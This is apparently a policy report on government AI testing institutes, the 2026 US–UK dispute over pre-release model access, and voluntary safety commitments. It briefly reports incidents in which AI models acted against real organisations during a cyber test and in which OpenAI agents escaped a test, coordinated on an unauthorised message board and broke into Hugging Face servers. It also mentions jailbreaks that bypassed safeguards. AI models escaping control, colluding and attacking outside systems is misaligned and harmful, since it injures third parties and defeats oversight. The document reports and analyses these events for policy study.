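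Companies are also writing standards themselves. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the proposed scale, severity would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. An agreed scale would have been useful in June, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether a bypass justified withdrawing a model. An institute could test whether companies apply such a scale honestly, even if the institute did not write it.

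### How much credit the institutes deserve

Most of the detailed evidence about fixes comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to those accounts, and NIST cites them for the "concrete security improvements" that followed CAISI's work. The institutes' endorsement makes the accounts somewhat more credible, since the institutes could have objected to anything false, but it is not a separate count of what the companies fixed.

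Companies and institutes also both benefit from reporting success. OpenAI writes that the joint work increases AI adoption and builds accountability and trust, and an institute needs results to justify its budget. Neither company describes a finding that it rejected, and an institute that depends on the company's consent has a reason not to publicise one. The lack of published failures is therefore weak evidence that failures are rare.

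In the institutes' defence, Beaumont argues that developers keep working with UK AISI because its tests are rigorous, reproducible and based on real-world risks. Companies give engineers' time and share commercial secrets for these tests, which suggests that they find the tests useful, although they may also want the goodwill of two governments. UK AISI has also published some unwelcome results, including the incident in its own tests and the finding about Astra.

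UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand AI's risks as well as help developers strengthen their systems. Even when a test leads to no fix, ministers can still learn from it what a model can do. That is a fair defence of the institute's budget, but it isn't evidence that testing makes companies safer.

In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government credits the institute with helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. The companies' accounts support this for some of the flaws, but it is much harder to tell whether the companies would have found them on their own.

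Anthropic says it had shown the institutes' testers which weaknesses it already knew about, so most of what they reported was probably new to it, which counts in the institutes' favour. It also says that public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle problems that require deep technical knowledge. If so, government testing complements the companies' other checks, at least for the most difficult attacks.

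A company and an institute could measure this contribution by searching for flaws separately and publishing only the counts, which would not reveal how any attack works. If the company finds 40 flaws, the institute finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the institute has added 10 that the company missed. Since the company found a third of the institute's flaws, it may have found about a third of all flaws. That would put the total at about 120, including 70 that neither team has found. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way.

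The estimate of 120 would be too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams would tend to find the easy ones. The institute's testers would also have to start without the company's list of known weaknesses. That would make their search less focused, since Anthropic found that sharing internal documents helped testers focus on the most valuable targets instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses".

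## Trust between allied governments: the 2026 dispute over British testing

If allied governments trust each other's tests of frontier models, they don't have to repeat the work, and companies don't have to host separate testers from each allied country. Governments spent more than two years building arrangements to support this trust. In September 2026 the White House disrupted the closest of these partnerships by asking two American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

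### How joint tests could build trust

Suppose a British team reports that a model solved 45% of a set of hacking tasks, and an American team reports 30%. One team may have made a mistake, or may have allowed the model more attempts or more computing power. Officials in a third country can't tell which, so neither number is much use to them. If the institutes agree on a method and run it together on the same model, they can find out why their results differ. After enough of these exercises, a government might accept an ally's result without repeating the test.

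Aviation regulators have reached that stage. The European regulator normally accepts much of the American regulator's work on Boeing aircraft, so Boeing avoids a second full examination. After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 cast doubt on the American examination of that aircraft, the European regulator insisted on reviewing it itself.

AI adds a difficulty because a tester may need early access to a model that is good at breaking into computers, possibly with its safeguards switched off. The developer's home government therefore has to trust its ally with the model as well as the measurements, and it could easily trust the ally with only one of them.

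### From a bilateral agreement to a network

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety. Their countries' AI safety institutes would align their methods, share information about models, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test of a publicly available model. The memorandum was a statement of intent. It did not oblige any company to hand over a model, and either side could stop cooperating without breaking a law.

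By the end of the year the institutes had jointly tested two unreleased models. The tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyber-attacks and software development. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* notes that under jailbreaks the model gave "answers that should have been prevented". OpenAI's o1 solved some cryptography challenges that every comparison model had failed. These findings were useful, and the joint reports show that the two teams could work together under time pressure. The reports are weaker evidence of trust between the allies, because both institutes had access to the models, so neither had to take the other's word.

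In May 2024, governments announced in Seoul an international network that extended the idea to more countries. When it first met, in San Francisco that November, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. For the meeting, British, American and Singaporean experts had prepared a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1, covering its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts that were missing from a document. The pilot served mainly to compare testing methods and did little to test whether the model was safe.

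Singapore then led an exercise in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The testers also tried using a language model to grade the answers, and found that people still had to check its grades. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber-attacks. Its main lesson was that testers who grade only an agent's final result can miss unsafe steps along the way, so somebody has to read the record of what the agent did.

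All this helps institutes understand each other's numbers. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they could not show whether one government would let another examine an unreleased model.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to Digital Watch, Britain's role is to coordinate work on consistent scientific standards for advanced AI. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American bodies had already done with theirs, and describes a narrower purpose. Governments can agree on how to measure a model without committing to act on the result. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since its institute has a mandate to guard against foreign regulation.

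### What other members gain

Japan, for example, relies on other members. Its institute studies evaluation methods and develops standards, and many of its staff, including some leaders, work there part-time and keep jobs in industry. It works with the British and American institutes to align their approaches, and Japan and the United States agreed on interoperable standards at a summit in April 2024. These standards could spare a Japanese company from testing the same product twice under different rules. Digital Watch warned that Japan's strategy depends on stable international relations and that its efforts could suffer if cooperation declined.

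Canada has a simpler reason to take part, since it set up its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. It develops guidance jointly with other members. Singapore benefits from the joint work and also contributes to it by leading the language tests. These matter because a test in English is not much help to a government whose citizens use the model in Malay.

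The members that test the fewest frontier models themselves have the most to gain from shared findings. If UK AISI loses access to new models, Japan and Canada may therefore lose some of those findings, to the extent that UK AISI is free to share confidential results with them. They would keep the common methods, which don't depend on access to any particular model.

Shared results may not be enough for some governments. In May 2026, a month after UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). They may have wanted to look for holes in their own computer systems, which they could not do with a British report. But a country that has to run every important test itself gets much less from the network than its founders hoped.

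### The White House request

The request to withhold models from Britain followed a summer in which the US government took increasing control over who could use them. In June it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Later that month it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to another outlet's report cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could have access to new models from both developers. According to Jones, the export controls raised fears that access to the most advanced models could end without warning.

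In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations but not to UK AISI. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners" as quickly as possible. eWeek, citing the Financial Times, reported that the decision caused concern in the British government and at UK AISI.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the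 National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security.

An unnamed senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable if a model can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, since every additional user before the repairs adds some risk. The second was that "they're American companies", and the official added that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Trump's own objection seems to have been broader, since he had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

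The claim about policy is hard to reconcile with earlier practice. The two institutes had tested models jointly in 2024, and OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra the same week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The official may have meant a policy that began in the summer. Or American testers may have finished with Astra before British testers started, in which case OpenAI had already done what the White House wanted.

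That summer, Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during a UK AISI cyber test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, and that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. An American official could have cited this as a reason for caution about British testing, but it was not among the reasons Politico reported.

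Neither company publicly objected to the request. Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it, according to Politico, while OpenAI's response is less clear. Both declined to comment. Some accounts treat Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to the request, but the decision came about three weeks before the request became public. Either officials had asked privately by early September, or Anthropic held the model back without a specific request. The second possibility is more worrying for Britain, because it would mean that a company might withhold a model merely to stay on good terms with Washington.

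On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the report, which said that UK AISI would regain access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes. The initial news of the reversal rested on the Telegraph's report alone. Reuters asked Trump's representatives and the two companies about it but got no immediate response, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

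Relations between UK AISI and Anthropic seem to have survived. On 23 October they published parallel investigations of the Mythos 5 incident. This shows that the two were still working together, but not that the American government had changed its policy, because British testers already had that model.

### Fragile cooperation or valued cooperation

On one reading, the dispute shows that cooperation based on goodwill can end at once, since nobody had to repeal a law, leave a treaty or give notice. A White House office made a request, the companies did not publicly object, and the world's best-funded government testing body could no longer count on seeing new American models before release.

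The other reading gives more weight to the reported reversal in October, which came only 17 days after the request became public. That is quick for a dispute between governments. Officials in Washington may have decided that British testing was worth having, or that the issue didn't justify a quarrel with Britain.

The figure of seventeen days understates the interruption. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been out for more than five weeks. The three models released on 22 September, which Kelly said the request also covered, had been out for nearly three. UK AISI could still examine released models, but it could no longer find flaws before customers started using them. Its work with OpenAI on GPT-5 had taken about three months, so an interruption of a few weeks can use up much of the time available for a test.

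The reversal could also have had little to do with the value of British testing. The Straits Times links it to a softer American position on AI safety generally. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If attitudes in Washington were changing anyway, the White House might have dropped the request whatever it thought of UK AISI. Britain may also have offered something in return. Since the original request was only to wait for an American review, some of the apparent reversal could be the end of that wait.

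The governments could settle much of this, without revealing anything sensitive about the models, by disclosing how Britain learned of the request and who in Washington argued for the reversal. If American officials had warned Britain and given an end date, the dispute was mostly about scheduling. If UK AISI first heard of the request from a company, the partnership was weaker. Support for the reversal from staff at the American institute who wanted the British results would be good evidence that the United States relies on those results, but support from diplomats who wanted to end a row would not.

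The terms of access since October matter most. Before the dispute, UK AISI could work on unreleased models for weeks or months, sometimes with their safeguards removed. A return to those terms would support the more hopeful reading. If UK AISI now has to wait for American testers to finish and gets only a few days with a model before release, the White House has kept most of what it asked for. A written promise of notice before any future interruption would support the hopeful reading more strongly, because it would show that the United States was willing to limit its own freedom to act.

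The first reading would be partly right even with the best answers, because the cooperation did stop, and permission restored after lobbying can be withdrawn again. The quick reversal shows at most that the United States loses something when the cooperation stops. That gives Britain some protection, but probably gives less to network members with smaller institutes, which have less to offer in return.

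The dispute also provides little evidence about whether the United States trusts British test results. The official's reasons were about who should get the model first, and nobody involved publicly questioned UK AISI's competence. The United States might trust the results completely and still want access first.

### Britain as an honest broker

Some people think that Britain could test frontier models on behalf of a wider group of countries. Olson (2026), in *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*, argued in May that AI lacks government oversight and that Britain is better placed than the United States to provide it. Unlike UK AISI, the American institute has a mandate to protect American technology from foreign rules, so other countries may suspect it of being gentle with American models and hard on Chinese ones.

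The British government makes a similar claim. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the day after the reported reversal, Narayan (2026) said that Britain would play its part internationally because of its capability and "the foundations of our trust". He gave UK AISI a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop what he calls a "new global code" for AI.

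UK AISI's conduct during the dispute supports the claim that it is independent. It published its unfavourable finding about Astra only four days after Politico's report, even though an institute hoping to regain access to American models had a reason to withhold such a finding.

But a broker needs both sides to accept it, and Britain is not entirely neutral. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the government plans to use frontier AI to protect its own departments from cyber-attacks, which makes it a customer of the industry it would judge. China may also doubt the neutrality of a close American ally. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China, but describes its path as "delicate". The RAND survey found that many Americans who want oversight would prefer a multinational arrangement,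 but this does not mean they want a British one.

The American mandate is a bigger obstacle. It allows cooperation with UK AISI, which regulates nobody, and a British test that finds a flaw in an American product helps the company that made it. But if other governments used the results to write binding rules, such as a global code, the American institute might have to oppose those rules as foreign regulation. The more UK AISI's findings influence such rules, the more reason Washington has to restrict what UK AISI can see. The network's stated purpose is now common work on measurement, which avoids this conflict as long as nobody attaches consequences to the measurements.

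Britain's lack of a law on frontier AI therefore has some diplomatic value, but it also weakens the country's authority when it asks others for rules. Breese reports that Narayan resisted a domestic law by saying that copyright already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this was an overstatement, because a developer can lawfully train a model on licensed material.

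In his October speech, Narayan compared Britain's present task to the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports his point that governments need expertise as well as laws. However, UK AISI is in a weaker position than the inspectors were, because it has no right to examine models equivalent to their legal right to enter mills.

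In December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. She also contrasted UK AISI's funding of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He feared that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to foreign technology, including technology it needs to defend itself. The government would rather seek an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency.

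Reynolds' fear is easy to understand after the events of the summer and autumn. But voicing it in public undermines enforcement in the UK, because it makes the threat of a law an even weaker reason for companies to cooperate with UK AISI.

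## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Britain and the United States both rely mainly on AI companies' consent, so a lot depends on whether companies keep promises that aren't legally binding. When researchers scored 16 companies on promises made to the White House from 2023 onwards, the average company could show that it had kept about half of them. Since June 2026 the US government has put much more pressure on the companies while still calling its arrangements voluntary, which makes it harder to tell how much of their good behaviour is by choice.

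### The case for and against self-governance

The best argument for industry self-governance is that companies know their own systems. A developer watches a model throughout training, sees how customers use it and knows which safeguards have failed. The developer can also rewrite a rule in weeks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal, aim for more than minimizing legal risk, and follow one set of rules across countries with different laws.

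Companies also have reputations to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy about AI testing, cites these publications as an example of the openness that safety work needs. Six weeks is fast compared with air accident investigations, which often take a year or more to produce a final report.

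But reputational pressure seems to have worked better after the attack than before it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier. A warning that stays inside a company doesn't harm its reputation, so the company may feel little pressure until something goes wrong in public.

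One argument against self-governance is that companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can sign a promise and then ignore it, keep only part of it, or carry it out in a way that outsiders cannot check. Even a well-meaning company may fail if its promise depends on suppliers or competitors who have promised nothing. Signing may also persuade people that the company has changed its behaviour, although this risk may be smaller than it looks because many Americans are already suspicious of rules that AI companies propose.

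A company can loosen its voluntary rules as quickly as it can tighten them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable in a race, but it weakens the commitment when competitive pressure is strongest.

### How companies scored on the White House promises

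The White House secured eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems.

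Wang and colleagues split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. The whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had had only five months to meet the commitments, scored lowest, at 13%.

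The average conceals large differences between promises:

| What the company promised to do | Companies that showed they did it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Attack its models over the full list of risks | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
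| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Companies did much worse on the promises that cost money or reveal weaknesses. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and 11 companies met none.

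A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may still have protected them, because Wang and colleagues gave points only for public evidence. They acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that too much detail about security could help an attacker. They defend their approach by arguing that the companies had made these promises in public and had said they favoured transparency. Each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

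This rule probably makes companies' weight security look worse than it is, since a serious developer has strong commercial reasons to protect its most valuable asset from theft. But the rule makes sense for judging whether the public has grounds to believe a promise, because outsiders cannot rely on security measures they have no way of seeing.

Other features of the scoring also inflated the companies' results. Eight of them had no models that produce images, video or sound, and still received full marks for labelling such content. Counting only the indicators that applied to them, companies met about 50% instead of 53%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents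 the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The promises were hard to score because some were vague, such as the commitment to "generally" advance privacy. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, but because companies met about half of the indicators, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large to be explained by the wording.

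The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because none cover the period before July 2023. A company may have been attacking its own models to test them for years before it promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done to keep each promise, partly to separate new actions from old ones.

The US AI Safety Institute did help with one promise, which was to share information with government. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to score for this, through their testing agreements with the institute. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining the institute's consortium of companies and researchers, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies shared non-public information with the government there. The testing agreements suggest that an institute can complement voluntary promises by giving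 companies somebody competent to share information with and giving outsiders a sign that companies are sharing it.

### Why Forum members scored higher

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may help, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, but the difference in scores doesn't establish that it does.

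However, the members already differed from the other signatories before they joined the Forum. All six had signed in the first round, in July 2023, and the only other company to do so was Inflection. It scored 37%, but it is a poor comparison because it lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. With no other early signer outside the Forum, these data can't separate the effect of signing early from that of membership. The members also have large budgets and build frontier models, which the promises were mainly about, while some of the other signatories hardly develop models at all.

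Membership also earns some credit directly. Seven companies scored for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, largely because they were in the Frontier Model Forum. That accounts for one indicator in a gap of about ten between members and non-members. The rest of the gap could reflect help from the Forum or, equally, the kind of company that joins. Scores from before and after Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 would have been more informative than a single score for each company.

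### The Seoul promise and later scorecards

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches stated thresholds. Four more companies made the same promise later. In 2025, METR found that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework that August.

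This record is somewhat better than the 2023 average, perhaps because companies promised a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could see who had missed the deadline. Holding back a dangerous model when it reaches a threshold is a harder promise to keep than publishing a framework, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has honestly measured how close its model is to that threshold.

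It is also hard to tell whether Chinese companies have kept similar promises. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess models before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. DeepSeek may well have kept its promise, but it would get no credit under the method used to assess the White House commitments.

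Later scorecards are no more encouraging. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight leading developers on safety, and the best grade was a C+. The same month, the Foundation Model Transparency Index reported that companies' average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Its questions had changed, so companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. From 2026, scorecards will be a poorer measure of voluntary behaviour, because California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

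### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry allows a better test of self-governance than the newer AI industry, because researchers could follow its companies for years. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years the association did not punish members who ignored them or require outside checks.

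King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for the size and type of each plant. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their part of the industry, and after the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

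The programme may not have made its members worse, since companies with stubborn pollution problems may have had the most reason to join and the most difficulty improving. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern for reputation and peer pressure are enough to make companies keep their commitments, because chemical companies had plenty of both after Bhopal.

The dirtier chemical companies also joined their industry's programme, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's members had the best scores, which is another reason not to judge a programme by comparing members and non-members at one moment. King and Lenox could measure change because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year. AI has no comparable public record, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

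### The unpublished testing framework

The next US scheme made outside checking even harder. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which were powerful enough to be covered. The parent agency of the US testing institute is only consulted on the scheme's design.

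Officials finished the framework by the deadline and went through it with leading companies on 4 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would learn the details. In September, CBS News found that it was still unpublished. In November, the administration declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy, the non-profit behind the lawsuit, despite an agreement the two had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

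Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and even the developer's staff may have only limited access to them. The framework seems to exclude models with freely downloadable weights, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

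There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, accepts this but argues that the standard and the process for challenging a decision should not be secret. The order classifies only the testing process. According to Protect Democracy, a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

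In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty-eight organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework. They warned that secrecy could erode public trust in government oversight of AI, and that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. The letter includes no measurement of trust, but its warning is consistent with the election-audit experiments, in which people favoured counties that published their results. Secrecy also makes compliance harder to judge. When researchers looked for evidence that companies had kept their 2023 promises, they could at least read the promises first.

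### Pressure behind the voluntary label

While officials were writing the framework, the government was already using stronger methods. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. When Mythos 5 returned, it went first to partners government agencies had chosen. Neither the partners' names nor the selection criteria are public. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to give its most advanced models only to partners the government had vetted.

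In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, which it described as a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Within days the broadcaster CNBC reported, according to Quartz (2026), that it would be a central body with authority to decide which partners get new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the partners for their own restricted programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House told CNBC that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed, according to Constantin. The claim that companies need government approval is therefore weakly sourced, although the treatment of Mythos 5 makes it plausible.

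These episodes show that the US government can change what companies do without passing a law. They are poor evidence that the government makes companies follow safety standards, because most of the pressure concerned who could use a model. In September, the government used similar influence to keep new models from British testers, which if anything reduced testing.

### The September Accord and its deadlines

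On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan of internal controls and independent audits. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

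The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentioned plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

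The Accord originally had no dates. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
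| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check whether it complies |

Named actions with dates are better than promises to advance privacy "generally". Within two months it should be fairly clear which companies have hired an auditor and announced a roadmap. The last item is weaker because companies only have to "aim" to hold a meeting, so they can hardly fail to comply.

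Still, a company could meet every deadline without making any model safer. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the listed commitments do not require them to publish anything. The minimum standards are internal, so a company can presumably set them at the level it already meets. Large developers have had safety teams for years, so the first item may require little more than an announcement from them.

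Each company also hires its own auditor, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The published commitments neither include nor rule out the remedies from the Gujarat trial, such as random assignment and independent rechecks.

The Accord might increase public trust more than it improves safety. News that six companies had hired outside auditors could reassure the public before the auditors had found anything, given how people responded to external audits in the experiment on AI firms.

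### When a voluntary scheme is still voluntary

The testing framework is legally voluntary. The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Opponents had worried about such a requirement during the drafting. The final version also cut the government's maximum period of access from 90 days to 30.

Tillipman argues that the disclaimer can be sincere and still make little difference, because the government is also a very large customer. An agency can give bidders credit for taking part in the framework, and later make participation a condition of the contract. Similarly, FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and eventually became law. Contractors can also pass such conditions on to their suppliers, so a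 developer that sells nothing to the government may still face them through its customers.

In the game-theoretic models, which use invented numbers, a developer earns 10 from selling to everybody, and compliance costs 2. If the government accounts for a tenth of sales, losing its custom costs only 1, so the developer can afford to refuse. If government contractors account for another fifth and follow the government's lead, refusal costs 3 and the developer complies. An order taking the model off the market costs the full 10, so even a one-in-four chance of such an order is enough to make the developer comply. Companies had reason to take such risks seriously in 2026. The government had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their contract dispute, though a court temporarily blocked the designation.

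Lending a model to testers for 30 days is probably much easier for a developer than changing how it builds models. Pressure may therefore be strong enough to get the government access but too weak to change safety practices, especially if officials have asked only for access.

A scheme can be voluntary even if refusing to join has consequences. Zhang and colleagues describe a European code of practice that companies may choose whether to sign. Those that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the legal obligations behind it. Both the code and the consequence of refusing are public. The American arrangements are much less predictable. A company cannot easily weigh up a refusal if the threshold is classified, the rules are unpublished and the response might be a contract condition or a ninety-minute order. The June order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.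 Under those conditions, a prudent company will agree to almost anything reasonable, so outsiders can infer little about whether it agreed willingly.

The Accord looks more voluntary than the testing framework, at least if Microsoft and Amazon suffer no penalty for staying out. It would be tested further if a signatory openly missed one of the deadlines. If the company faced no consequences, the Accord would have much the same weakness as the 2023 promises. If the government withdrew contracts or restricted the company's models, it would be enforcing the Accord, but under rules the public had never seen.

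## Institutes without legal powers compared with regulators that have them

A law can protect companies from the secret rules and sudden orders that the US government relied on in 2026. The EU has such a law for general-purpose AI models, and since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to fine companies that break it. Britain's institute has more technical staff than the EU unit that evaluates these models, but no legal powers. A committee of MPs now wants Parliament to address this through legislation.

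### The five steps of enforcement

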